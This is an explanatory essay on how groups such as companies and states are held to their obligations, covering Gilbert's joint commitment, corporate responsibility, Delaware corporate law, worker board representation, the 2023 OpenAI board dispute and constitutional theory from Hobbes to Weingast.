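The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who act together owe one another something that their personal goals cannot explain. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) imagines that Sue Jones is out walking alone when Jack Smith begins to walk beside her. Each would like this to continue, but neither knows that the other would, so they are clearly not yet out for a walk together. Gilbert thinks that this would still be true if both wishes became obvious, or even if Jack and Sue told each other about them, because the wishes alone would not explain what people on a walk together owe each other.

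Gilbert considers what happens if Jack absent-mindedly draws ahead of Sue. If they are out for a walk together, she is entitled to call out to him, with some impatience, to slow down, and we would expect both of them to understand this. If they merely know that they have the same goal, Sue can predict that Jack will slow down, and he would be foolish not to, but she has no obvious right to complain if he doesn't. Gilbert doubts that this right is a moral one, because people with no concept of moral duty could presumably still go for walks together.

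On her account, the right arises when Jack asks if he may join Sue and she says that it would be nice. Each has then openly expressed readiness to walk together, and both become committed at the same moment. They have a single joint commitment that neither can cancel alone, whereas in an exchange of promises each person makes a separate commitment. Gilbert calls them a plural subject, meaning people who are jointly committed to act as one body with a certain goal, belief or principle. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) traces the right to rebuke to the fact that they created the commitment together. Sue helped to determine what Jack ought to do, so she has the standing to demand that he do it.

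If Jack wants to go home halfway, he therefore needs Sue's agreement, unless they understood from the start that either could stop at any time. If he sprains his ankle, he only has to tell her that he can't go on. He may have good moral reasons to leave without her agreement, but he will still have broken a commitment to her.

Gilbert and Bratman disagree about whether people can act together while secretly wanting the joint activity to fail. In the later article, Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but Marta plans to start a quarrel on the way and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert thinks they are still walking to the bank together, because their joint commitment stands. On Bratman's account they are not, because neither intends that they get there. A follower of Bratman could say that the two are only pretending, and that each wrongs the other in the ordinary way,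 by encouraging the other to rely on them and then letting the other down.

That reply is less convincing when the plan is immoral. A burglar will be furious if his lookout wanders off, though morality hardly requires the lookout to stay. Gilbert would agree that the lookout should leave, but still say he owed it to the burglar to stay. Her critics can say that the burglar's anger shows only that he expected loyalty, and it is hard to think of a case that would settle the disagreement.

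Gilbert's view lies between the two camps. She agrees with individualists that only people are needed to make a commitment, but she denies that a joint commitment is a sum of personal ones.

### From the walk to the state

Gilbert holds that every social group is a plural subject, and she compares her account with Hobbes's covenant, in which people agree with one another to be governed and so unite their wills into one. She later applied the idea to citizens in general, in an argument summarized in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation*. She argues that political societies are social groups, and that social groups exist because their members have made a joint commitment. People who make a joint commitment owe it to one another to conform to it. Members of a political society are therefore obligated to one another to support its political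 institutions. Gilbert thinks this follows from the concepts of obligation, membership and political society.

The usual objection is that most citizens never committed themselves to anything. Jack asked and Sue said yes, but most people are born into their state and nobody asks them. They pay taxes and obey the police, but they would do that even without a commitment, to stay out of prison. The size of a state is a lesser problem, because Gilbert allows that people can be jointly committed without knowing each other and can authorise one person to make further commitments for them. But each of them must still have openly expressed readiness to be committed.

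A defender of Gilbert could find that expression in voting, swearing an oath or talking about what "we" should do about the deficit. This covers many citizens but not those who keep quiet. Gilbert also accepts that people can enter a joint commitment under coercion, which would cover more. But including coerced commitments makes the conclusion less interesting, because on her view the resulting obligation is not a moral one, and a frightened citizen may have strong moral reasons to ignore it.

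In 1990 Gilbert asked whether every American forms a plural subject with every other. She replied that the population of the United States is not obviously a clear example of a social group. This reply protects her definition from the objection but makes it less useful in politics. On her account, residents who have made no commitment are not members and so owe the others nothing, and we can't tell how many there are without finding out what people have said and done.

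### Who was to blame for the ferry

The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is a hard case for individualists, because no individual seemed fully to blame. Pettit (2007) recounts in *Responsibility Incorporated* that the inquiry found poor routines of checking and management. Suppose, to simplify, that a seaman missed a safety check, an officer assumed he had done it, and a manager on shore had never told anyone to confirm that the check was done. Each made a small mistake that would usually have done no harm.

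The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez (1983) argues in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* that an act originates in whoever formed the intention to do it and carried it out by moving a body they directly control. In his view, a corporation has no mind to form intentions and no body it directly controls, so its acts originate in its members. Velasquez (2003) adds in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* that realists misunderstand "as-if" intentions, the kind we ascribe when we treat something as if it had a mind.

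This test fits fraud better than the ferry disaster. Nobody intended the ship to sink, and the summary of Velasquez's 1983 argument explicitly sets aside negligence and omissions. An individualist has to add that people are responsible for what their roles required them to notice or prevent. The seaman and the officer are then each to blame for a lapse, and the manager for the missing instruction. The directors may be to blame for never asking about safety, and List would allow that even regulators who licensed the company could share responsibility. If this blame still seems too small for almost 200 deaths, the individualist will say that bad luck explains the rest.

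On Ludwig's account, the company's members are agents of what its officials do for it. This does not fill the gap either, because someone can be an agent of an outcome without intending it or being at fault. Garcia-Godinez complains in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) that philosophers have given too little attention to when proxies, and those they act for, are responsible.

Realists say that the company was also to blame, because it ran ships without an adequate system of checks. List compares the company to a person in reply to the objection that it could do nothing without its members. A person can do nothing without her cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, but her actions are not the cerebellum's actions, and would not be even if a device that was itself an agent did the cerebellum's work. The comparison shows that a whole can be responsible for something we don't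 blame on its parts. But a seaman, unlike a cerebellum, can know what the company is doing and object to it, so we have much more reason to blame him for his part.

List also reports the philosopher Hein Duijf's suggestion that if a gap seems unacceptable, we could expand what individuals are responsible for instead of blaming the group. That would close part of the gap in the ferry case, since directors can have a duty to set up proper checks. It would not help if everyone had acted reasonably on the information they had.

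### Punishing the company

Velasquez also argues that if a company is morally responsible, it is liable to blame and punishment, but nobody can punish a company without hurting its members, some of whom may be innocent. Shoemaker (2019) notes that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and lying and agreed to pay 4.5 billion dollars in fines. That money came from a company whose shareholders mostly had nothing to do with drilling.

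As it stands, the argument would also rule out prison, which hurts the innocent children of guilty parents, yet few people think courts should never use it. Shareholders also accept the risk of losses in return for a share of the profits, so they have a weaker complaint than an employee who loses her job because of a fine.

Individualists also worry that guilty people will escape if everyone blames the company. Santa Clara University's *Manuel Velasquez : Responsibility for Corporate Misconduct* reports this worry from a blog post on which Velasquez commented. The post conceded that individuals cannot always be blamed. The danger is real if a company can pay to end an investigation before anyone finds out who gave the orders, but the state can fine a company and prosecute its managers too.

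Amy Sepinwall, a professor at the Wharton School, allows that a corporation might be a moral agent but denies that it can be blameworthy in its own right, because it has no emotions and so cannot feel guilt. Even if she is right, a fine could make a company safer, since a board can respond to a loss of money without anyone feeling guilty.

### Refusal and redesign

If only members act, every check on a group is a check on people in roles. Voters can remove an official, a court can jail a manager, and a clerk can refuse to make a payment. Inside the group, refusal is the most important check, because orders accomplish nothing unless someone carries them out. If the members cannot refuse, no one inside the group can stop it. Outsiders may still be able to stop it, but if they belong to a group themselves, they also need people who are willing to act.

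On Gilbert's account, members have the standing to demand that others, including their leaders, keep to what they have jointly accepted. Leaders can ignore a rebuke, so this obligation alone does not constrain them. Joint commitment also complicates refusal, because a clerk who refuses to take part in a fraud may be breaking a commitment to her colleagues, although on Gilbert's view she may be morally required to break it.

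Realists can use all the individualist's checks and add others that apply to the group itself. A regulator could stop the ferry company from sailing until the company required a report before every departure that the ship was safe. That requirement would still apply after the whole crew had left, whereas dismissing the careless seaman would leave his replacement with the same bad routine. A fine on the company would also give its board a reason to look for faults that were no one person's job to find.

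An individualist can also support the new routine, since it consists of rules for what the captain and crew must do. The practical disagreement is mainly over whether to punish a company when none of its members is seriously at fault. On either view, the routine needs people who will follow it, and it will not keep the ship in port if the captain sails without the report and nobody aboard dares to object.

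## How firms are held to what they owe their members

Whether a firm keeps its obligations to its members depends on who its members are. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known answer in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He called shareholders the owners of the business and executives their employees, whose job is to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.

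Shareholders do not own a company's property. Mr Macaura, who held nearly all the shares in an Irish timber company, insured its timber in his own name, and most of it burned. The House of Lords ruled in 1925 that the insurers owed him nothing, because the timber belonged to the company. Shares entitle their holders to elect directors and receive any dividends the directors declare.

If a group's members are the people whose participation makes it up, workers have a stronger claim to be members of a firm than investors do. An engineer at ASML spends her days carrying out the company's plans, while a saver whose pension fund holds ASML shares may not know that it does. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), the law professors Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout count both workers and investors as members, because both put in skills or money that would be worth less elsewhere. In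 their view, the board's task is to arbitrate between them.

Defenders of shareholders reply that a contract can fix a worker's wage in advance but can't fix the shareholders' return, which is whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else, so shareholders need control and a promise of loyalty. This is a good argument for giving them some protection, but workers' contracts have gaps too. An engineer may spend ten years mastering machines that only one company makes, and no clause in her contract compensates her for those years if the company dismisses her.

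### How much a firm can owe

People also disagree about how far a firm's duties extend. On the instrument view, the purpose for which founders set up an organisation limits what it can owe. Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that affluent people should give much of their income to the world's poor, uses the example of an art gallery. It would be odd to accuse the gallery of wrongdoing because it spends its budget on paintings. The donors are more plausibly at fault, if anyone is, because they could have given to famine relief.

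French took the opposite view in his 1979 article, that corporations have whatever duties moral persons ordinarily have. On this full-duty view, a gallery that could save lives cheaply has the same reason to do so as anyone else.

The instrument view can't be right about every duty, because founders cannot give an organisation permissions they lack themselves. If three people may not poison a river, they may not do it by founding a dye company either. The view is more plausible about duties to help strangers, since donors and investors gave their money for a particular use.

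The philosopher Stephanie Collins defends very demanding duties for collectives in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* We usually think a person may decline to give up her life's projects for strangers, because morality would be asking too much of her. Collins denies that states, businesses and charities can make this complaint, whether because a duty asks too much of their members or because it frustrates the collective's own deep preferences. On her account, a collective can complain only that it is unable to do what we ask, or that other people would bear the burden.

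This conclusion is easier to accept if List is right that organisations do not matter in themselves, since a company's abandoning its plans would then not matter for the company's own sake. Its members' losses would still matter, so a firm that could fund a hospital only by cutting promised pensions would have a strong reason not to. But a firm with large reserves and no outstanding promises could not defend keeping its reserves as a person might defend keeping her savings. Its shareholders would probably answer that the reserves are really theirs.

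### Limits on purpose

The Dodge brothers tested that answer in court. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of about $112 million. Henry Ford, who held 58% of the shares, stopped the special dividends, which had totalled $41 million over the previous few years. He wanted to build a huge new plant, cut the price of his cars and employ more men. John and Horace Dodge held 10% of the shares and were building a rival car business, which the dividends could help fund.

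In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that directors must run a business corporation primarily for its shareholders' profit. It ordered the company to pay out about $19.3 million, of which Henry Ford's own share was about $11 million. The court refused to stop the company from building a new plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts. Later that year, Ford let it be known that he might start a competing company, and he bought out all the other shareholders, which left nobody who could bring such a case against him.

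Stout argues in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) that the famous passage about profit was unnecessary to the decision, which concerned a majority shareholder's treatment of the minority. Directors who want to pay generous wages can nearly always claim that this helps the company in the long run, and courts will accept it, so a duty to pursue profit mainly restrains directors who openly disclaim it. Ford's mistake was to talk as if he had made enough money. The founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist made a similar mistake when they defended a measure against their co-owner eBay by appealing to the site's community spirit, and a Delaware judge ruled against them in 2010.

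Founders who want a wider purpose can write one into the company's charter. Since 2013 Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. However, those others cannot enforce the balance. Only shareholders can sue to do so, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them.

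### Loyalty and care

A director's fiduciary duties are more specific. Loyalty requires her to put the company's interests ahead of her own, and care requires her to inform herself properly before she decides. The business judgment rule softens both duties because, as the Delaware Supreme Court explains in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), courts begin by presuming that directors have been faithful to them. For serious conflicts of interest, courts use the strictest standard, "entire fairness", under which the defendants must normally prove that both the price and the process were fair. The choice of standard often decides the case, because judges can dismiss many claims early under the business judgment rule but seldom under entire fairness.

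In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for breaching their duty of care because they had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. Delaware's legislature soon responded by letting companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. A careless director of a company that adopts this exemption still breaches her duty, but shareholders can't make her pay damages for it.

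These duties can also protect people outside the company. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, shareholders sued its directors for having no system to monitor food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), treating a failure even to try to oversee such a risk as bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. A ferry company's board could face the same claim. But the shareholders would be suing over the company's losses, so any damages would go to the company, not to the families of the dead.

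### Delaware's changes of 2025

Loyalty is hardest to ensure when a controlling shareholder does business with the company it controls. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, complained that the company had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho. A committee of directors approved the deal at $107 million, and it closed at $117 million without a vote by the other shareholders.

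Delaware's courts had accepted two safeguards for deals between a company and its controlling shareholder: approval by an independent committee of directors and approval by a majority of the other shareholders. In 2024 they held that a controller needed both safeguards to avoid the entire fairness standard. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), known as SB 21, made either one enough, except where the controller is buying out all the other shareholders.

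| Safeguards used | Before SB 21 | Under SB 21 (buyouts excepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Defendants must prove the deal fair | No protection unless the deal is fair |
| Committee only | Plaintiff must prove the deal unfair | No damages or other equitable relief |
| Shareholder vote only | Plaintiff must prove the deal unfair | No damages or other equitable relief |
| Both | Business judgment rule | No damages or other equitable relief |

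SB 21 also makes it harder to show that a committee was compromised. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under stock-exchange rules, courts must presume that she is disinterested unless the plaintiff has "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. The law also limits the records shareholders can inspect, mostly to formal documents such as minutes, board papers and annual accounts. This limit may matter as much as the law's other changes, because shareholders need evidence before they can bring any of these claims, and minutes seldom include evidence of favours to the controller.

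Supporters called the law a "reset" that would stop companies leaving the state, while opponents called it the "billionaire's bill", as the law firm Katten reports in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality Of Amendments To Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). According to LexBlog, the opponents included shareholders, members of the state bar and plaintiffs' lawyers. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Safe Harbors For Controlling-Party Transactions* traces the law partly to Tesla's move to Texas and to a judge's decision, later reversed by a higher court, to strike down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. The state senate passed the law 20–0. Companies and the people who control them had threatened to leave, and that threat loosened the law that had restrained them, although leaving is usually a weak remedy when shareholders use it.

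Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the jurisdiction of the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in February 2026. The Court of Chancery can still hear claims like his and decide whether a deal meets the law's conditions, and the legislature may change the legal consequences if it does. But the right to a hearing is of little use to a shareholder if the committee's approval has already ruled out every remedy.

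The lower court's decisions since then show that the conditions have some force. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, which Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) describes, a shareholder challenged the sale of the food company Whole Earth Brands to an investment vehicle controlled by the chief executive's father. According to the complaint, the chief executive had sent the family's investment firm an internal analysis valuing the shares at $9.73 when the market price was $3.84. The vehicle eventually bought the company for $4.875 a share. The board learned of the leak, yet later sent the chief executive confidential papers about the bid and assured shareholders that he had received nothing. Holders of 81% of the shares voted for the deal.

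The judge assumed the allegations were true to decide whether the case could go on, as courts do at that stage. She found that neither safeguard protected the deal, because the board had been reckless and the shareholders had voted on a misleading statement. But she dismissed the claims against the five outside directors, because the company's charter excused them from damages for carelessness. Only the chief executive and the executive chairman still face the claims.

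The presumption of independence had its first test in June 2026 in *Ayers v. Foley*, a suit over a $50 million share grant to a financial company's founder and the directors' own pay. The judge dismissed part of the suit and let the rest continue, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026). Bare allegations of business ties, shared board seats or joint investments in sports teams will no longer rebut the presumption, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*.

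### Votes, exit and liability

Shareholders can also replace the board. A small shareholder has little reason to study the candidates, since her vote will almost never decide the result, but large investors can get challengers elected. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board because the big index funds supported it. This cannot happen where the founders hold most of the votes. The Delaware court has blocked a plan to preserve the founders' voting control at the internet company Cloudflare, finding a reasonable chance that a committee had acted to appease them, as Law360 reports in *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. Cloudflare may now seek immediate review, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. In January the court will also hear a challenge to Meta's plan for nonvoting shares.

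In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving or by staying and complaining. He thought that complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave, but that when leaving is easy, the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

A shareholder in a listed company can leave in seconds by selling, but the company loses no money because someone else buys the shares. Managers suffer only if enough shareholders sell to lower the price, which cuts the value of the managers' own shares and may attract a buyer who would dismiss them. An employee who resigns takes her skills with her, so the company loses more when she leaves. Leaving is usually harder for her too, because she loses her pay and perhaps her health insurance, and has to find another job.

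Liability works differently, since a court can order a firm to pay an unpaid wage or compensate an injured worker without the agreement of any manager or voter. But the court can only take what the firm has. Shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, so a company can put a dangerous business in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt if something goes wrong. A worker who has won a judgment against the subsidiary then has to claim alongside its other creditors.

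### Do stronger rights change what firms do?

Early research suggested that shareholders' rights were very valuable. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, scored about 1,500 large American firms on 24 provisions that limit those rights, such as defences against takeovers. In the 1990s, buying the firms with the strongest shareholder rights and betting against those with the weakest earned 8.5% a year more than the firms' risk and other characteristics would predict.

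Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, found that the association between governance and returns disappeared after 2001, and they suggest that investors had learned to price in good governance. Johnson, Moorman and Sorescu (2009) argue in *A Reexamination of Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* that the association never existed, because the two sets of firms came from different industries. In any case, once prices reflect a firm's governance, we cannot use its later returns to judge whether that governance is good.

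Close votes give better evidence. Firms where a proposal wins 51% of the vote are probably much like firms where one wins 49%, so a difference in what happens next is likely to be due to the proposal passing. *The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) uses this comparison to study shareholder proposals on governance, most of them against takeover defences, and estimates that adopting one raises a firm's value by 2.8%. This is good evidence that such rights benefit shareholders, but it does not show whether the gain came from better management or at the workers' expense.

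For workers, the best evidence comes from Germany, where many companies must give employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats, but a reform in August 1994 exempted those founded from then on with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones remained bound. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares stock corporations founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after it. As a check, it also looks for the same difference among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

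A study of German firms where workers held a third of the board seats found no effect on wages, on wage differences between workers or on workers' share of the firm's income. It also found no evidence that owners invested less for fear that workers would capture the profits. If anything, firms with worker directors had more capital. These results count against both the claim that worker directors ruin companies and the hope that a third of the seats will bring workers more pay. The obvious explanation is that one third can always be outvoted. The study doesn't show what a majority of worker directors would do. And because German unions and works councils already give workers a say, board seats might add more in a country without them.

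*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) reports a similar result from Finland. In 1991, workers in firms with at least 150 employees gained a right to representation, which slightly raised productivity but did not reduce the number who left voluntarily. Under Hirschman's theory, we would expect fewer to leave. But the representatives mostly exchanged information with managers and had little power to change decisions, so the theory may apply only when workers have a stronger voice.

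### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 the AI company OpenAI gave its employees no formal say. It was a charity that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Its directors owed their duty to the charity's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he then resigned from the company. Helen Toner, one of the four, later gave examples, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

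The directors appointed one interim chief executive on Friday and another on Sunday. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The number soon passed 700, or over 90% of the staff. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

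The directors still had all their legal authority. They could have refused and kept control of a company with hardly any staff. According to the employees' letter, they had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. This may have been correct as a matter of duty, because they owed nothing to the company for its own sake. But the directors could pursue the mission only through people willing to work for them.

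Employees rarely have this much leverage. OpenAI's were hard to replace, and Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving. But a few resignations would have achieved nothing and exposed those who left. The letter largely solved this coordination problem, because everyone could see the number of signatures rise before anyone had to resign. Many employees also stood to gain financially from Altman's return, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a company valuation of 86 billion dollars. Toner has said that staff heard they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's destruction.

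The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had acted within their discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. If the dismissal was a mistake, the employees corrected it faster than any court could have. If it was justified, they defeated a check meant to protect people outside the company, who could not threaten to resign. Members use their leverage to serve their own interests and convictions, which may not match what the organisation owes to others.

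### After the board gave way

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its parent charity would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, it decided to keep the charity in control. Under the arrangement completed in October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation can appoint and remove all the directors of the business. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.

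The charity therefore formally kept the power that its directors had used in 2023. But when the arrangement took effect, nearly all of the charity's directors also sat on the board of the business, so if they dismissed the business's directors they would mostly be dismissing themselves. The restructuring also did not make the staff easier to replace, so a future board that removed a popular chief executive could face the same letter from staff threatening to resign. The attorneys general are better placed to resist such a threat, because their own offices would keep running even if everyone at OpenAI resigned.

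Employees have had less success when they object to what a company does than when they want their leader back. In the most encouraging case, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025. The signatories were a small minority of the staff, so protest can work without a threat of mass departure, but it gave them no control over the company's later decisions.

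A firm can also make exit and voice harder. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without fear of retaliation.

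In July 2026 employees of AI firms tried voice again, with an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff who worry about the speed of a whole industry have a harder task than OpenAI's had in 2023. Threatening to join a competitor doesn't help them when the competitor is in the same race, and leaving the field means giving up far more. But when a company argues that rivals would overtake it if it slowed down, employees organised across several companies have a better answer than employees of one. Their leverage will still depend on how many would stop work and how long the companies could manage without them.

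## How constitutions bind states stronger than any citizen

Employees who win a wage claim can rely on the state to collect the money if their firm refuses to pay. A citizen who wins a case against the state has no such backing, because the government commands the police who would carry out the judgment and can often change the law it has broken. Many governments still pay citizens who sue them, leave office when they lose elections and obey judges who command no soldiers, even though their power to enforce the law also seems to let them break it.

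Some theorists have concluded that rules for a sovereign cannot really be law. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost* (Hakimi 2025) describes the view that law needs an authority that can issue binding commands and use overriding force against anyone who disobeys. Because no world government enforces treaties, people often doubt that international law is really law. But *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) points out that constitutional law has all the features that raise this doubt. Neither a supreme court nor the International Court of Justice has troops, so if constitutions restrain governments, superior force can't be the explanation.

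### Hobbes and Locke on what a sovereign owes

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nine years of civil war. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he imagines people agreeing with one another to authorise one man or assembly to act for them all. The sovereign gains power from this covenant but is not a party to it, and so cannot break it.

Hobbes argues that the sovereign could not have been a party to the covenant that made him sovereign. He could not covenant with the people as a single body, because until they have a representative they are only a crowd. Separate covenants with each of them would be void, because every subject has authorised everything the sovereign does, so anyone who complained of the sovereign's act would be complaining of his own. If a subject claimed that the sovereign had broken the covenant and the sovereign denied it, no judge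 could decide between them, and they would have to settle the dispute by force.

The first two steps are weak. Several tenants can sign a lease with a landlord without forming a group agent. People also often authorise others within limits, as a club does when it gives its spokesperson one message to read out. Hobbes needs the authorisation to be unlimited, and his real reason is that if subjects could limit it, someone would have to judge when the sovereign had overstepped, and that person would then be the sovereign.

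In *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the sovereign must secure the people's safety but answers for this duty only to God, so nobody on earth checks whether he fulfils it. A ruler can therefore act wickedly without doing his subjects an injustice. They may defend themselves if he tries to kill them, and they no longer have to obey once he can't protect them. Otherwise they must rely on his self-interest, since a ruler's strength lies in the vigour of his subjects.

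John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) calls political power "fiduciary". People give it to a government for a purpose, chiefly to protect their lives, liberty and property, and a government that uses this power against them forfeits it. Company directors hold power on similar terms, but shareholders can ask a court whether the directors have been disloyal. Locke concedes that there is "no Judge on Earth" when a government and its people disagree, so the people must decide for themselves and, if necessary, take up arms.

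Locke therefore accepts the outcome that Hobbes feared but argues that it is less dangerous than it sounds. He says that people put up with great mistakes and many bad laws before they revolt, and that if their rulers treat them badly enough, they will rebel whatever philosophers tell them. He also insists that they may act before tyranny is complete, since a right to defend their liberty would be useless once they had lost it.

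Locke saw that the right to resist a government is nearly useless to a victim who stands alone. One or a few oppressed people can no more overturn a government than a madman can, if most of their neighbours think the matter does not concern them. The ruler is in danger once abuses reach the majority, or once the treatment of a few sets a precedent that seems to threaten everyone. Locke compares the people to a ship's passengers who notice that the captain, despite every detour, keeps returning to a course for Algiers, where he could sell them as slaves, though no single change of course would prove his intentions.

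### Binding oneself and binding others

A ruler or a people might accept limits because they foresee that their judgment could fail later. The standard illustration comes from *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. In calm times, a society might likewise protect itself against a later panic, for instance by requiring two thirds of the legislature to approve any change to basic rights.

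In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew much of his comparison between constitutions and Ulysses. Ulysses binds himself, but people who write a constitution mostly bind others, such as political rivals and later generations. For example, a party that expects to lose the next election may start to support independent courts while it can still appoint the judges. Ulysses also has sailors who can't hear the song to keep him tied, whereas a society has nobody outside itself to enforce its constitution.

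A realist about group agency could answer that the state binds itself, because it is the same agent before and after the commitment. This may well be right about treaties and debts, which survive changes of government. It doesn't remove Elster's worry, because the commitment may benefit some members and burden others. It also doesn't explain why the state won't release itself from the commitment when it wants to.

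James Madison, in *Federalist 51* (1788), proposed that the parts of government restrain one another. Each branch should have "a will of its own", and so should have little say in appointing the members of the others and no control over their pay. Officials would then defend their branch's powers because their own ambitions depend on those powers. Madison thought elected legislatures naturally dominate, so he wanted two chambers, chosen in different ways, and a president who could resist them. The states would further check the federal government. He also hoped that in a large country, with many interests and sects, a majority would seldom unite to oppress anyone.

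Hobbes thought that dividing a sovereign's powers would lead to war. He argued that a sovereign who gave up command of the army could not enforce the courts' judgments, and he blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the King, Lords and Commons shared sovereign powers. The American constitution divides these powers and has survived, although the country did have a civil war. *The Perils of Presidentialism* (Linz, 1990) gives Hobbes some support, arguing that when voters elect a president and a legislature separately, each can claim to speak for the people, and a deadlock between them may tempt the army to intervene.

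Political parties have caused more trouble for Madison's design in practice. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that American politicians' ambitions soon came to depend on their party more than on their branch. A senator from the president's party gains little by defending the Senate against him. The branches therefore compete mainly when different parties control them. Even then, a court or legislature that orders a president to stop has to rely on others to side with it if he refuses. Madison himself called dependence on the people the primary control on government and described his devices as "auxiliary precautions".

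### The ruler and two groups of citizens

In *Why a Constitution?* (1989), the political philosopher Russell Hardin argued that a constitution is more like a rule about which side of the road to drive on than like a contract. A contract needs an outside enforcer because each party might gain by cheating, whereas nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right. Once people have organised their affairs around a constitution, they obey it mainly because others do, and changing it would require a great many of them to change their behaviour at the same time.

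This is a better explanation of why citizens follow a constitution than of why a ruler does. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explained the ruler's compliance with a game in which citizens must coordinate to police the ruler. A ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B, and can violate the rights of one, both or neither. The groups then decide separately whether to resist, and resistance succeeds only if both take part.

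A simple example with two groups illustrates the difficulty. Each group has 8 if the ruler leaves it alone, and the ruler has 2. Robbing a group takes 6 from it, of which the ruler gets 3 and the rest is wasted. A group loses 1 by resisting. If both groups resist, they stop the robbery, and the ruler loses power and has nothing.

| Ruler's choice | Groups' response | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
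| Rob neither | Neither resists | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Rob B | Neither resists | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Rob B | Only B resists | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Rob B | Only A resists | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Rob B | Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Rob both | Neither resists | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Rob both | Only A resists | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Rob both | Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the ruler robs group B. Group A gets 8 if it stands by and 7 if it resists, whatever B does, so it stands by. B knows this and gives in, because resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. The ruler gets away with the robbery, although the two groups together could have stopped it.

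Robbing both groups would bring the ruler more, but it is riskier, so a cautious ruler will rob only one. When both are robbed, each group will resist if it expects the other to, since resisting together leaves it with 7 rather than 2, and will give in if it expects to be alone.

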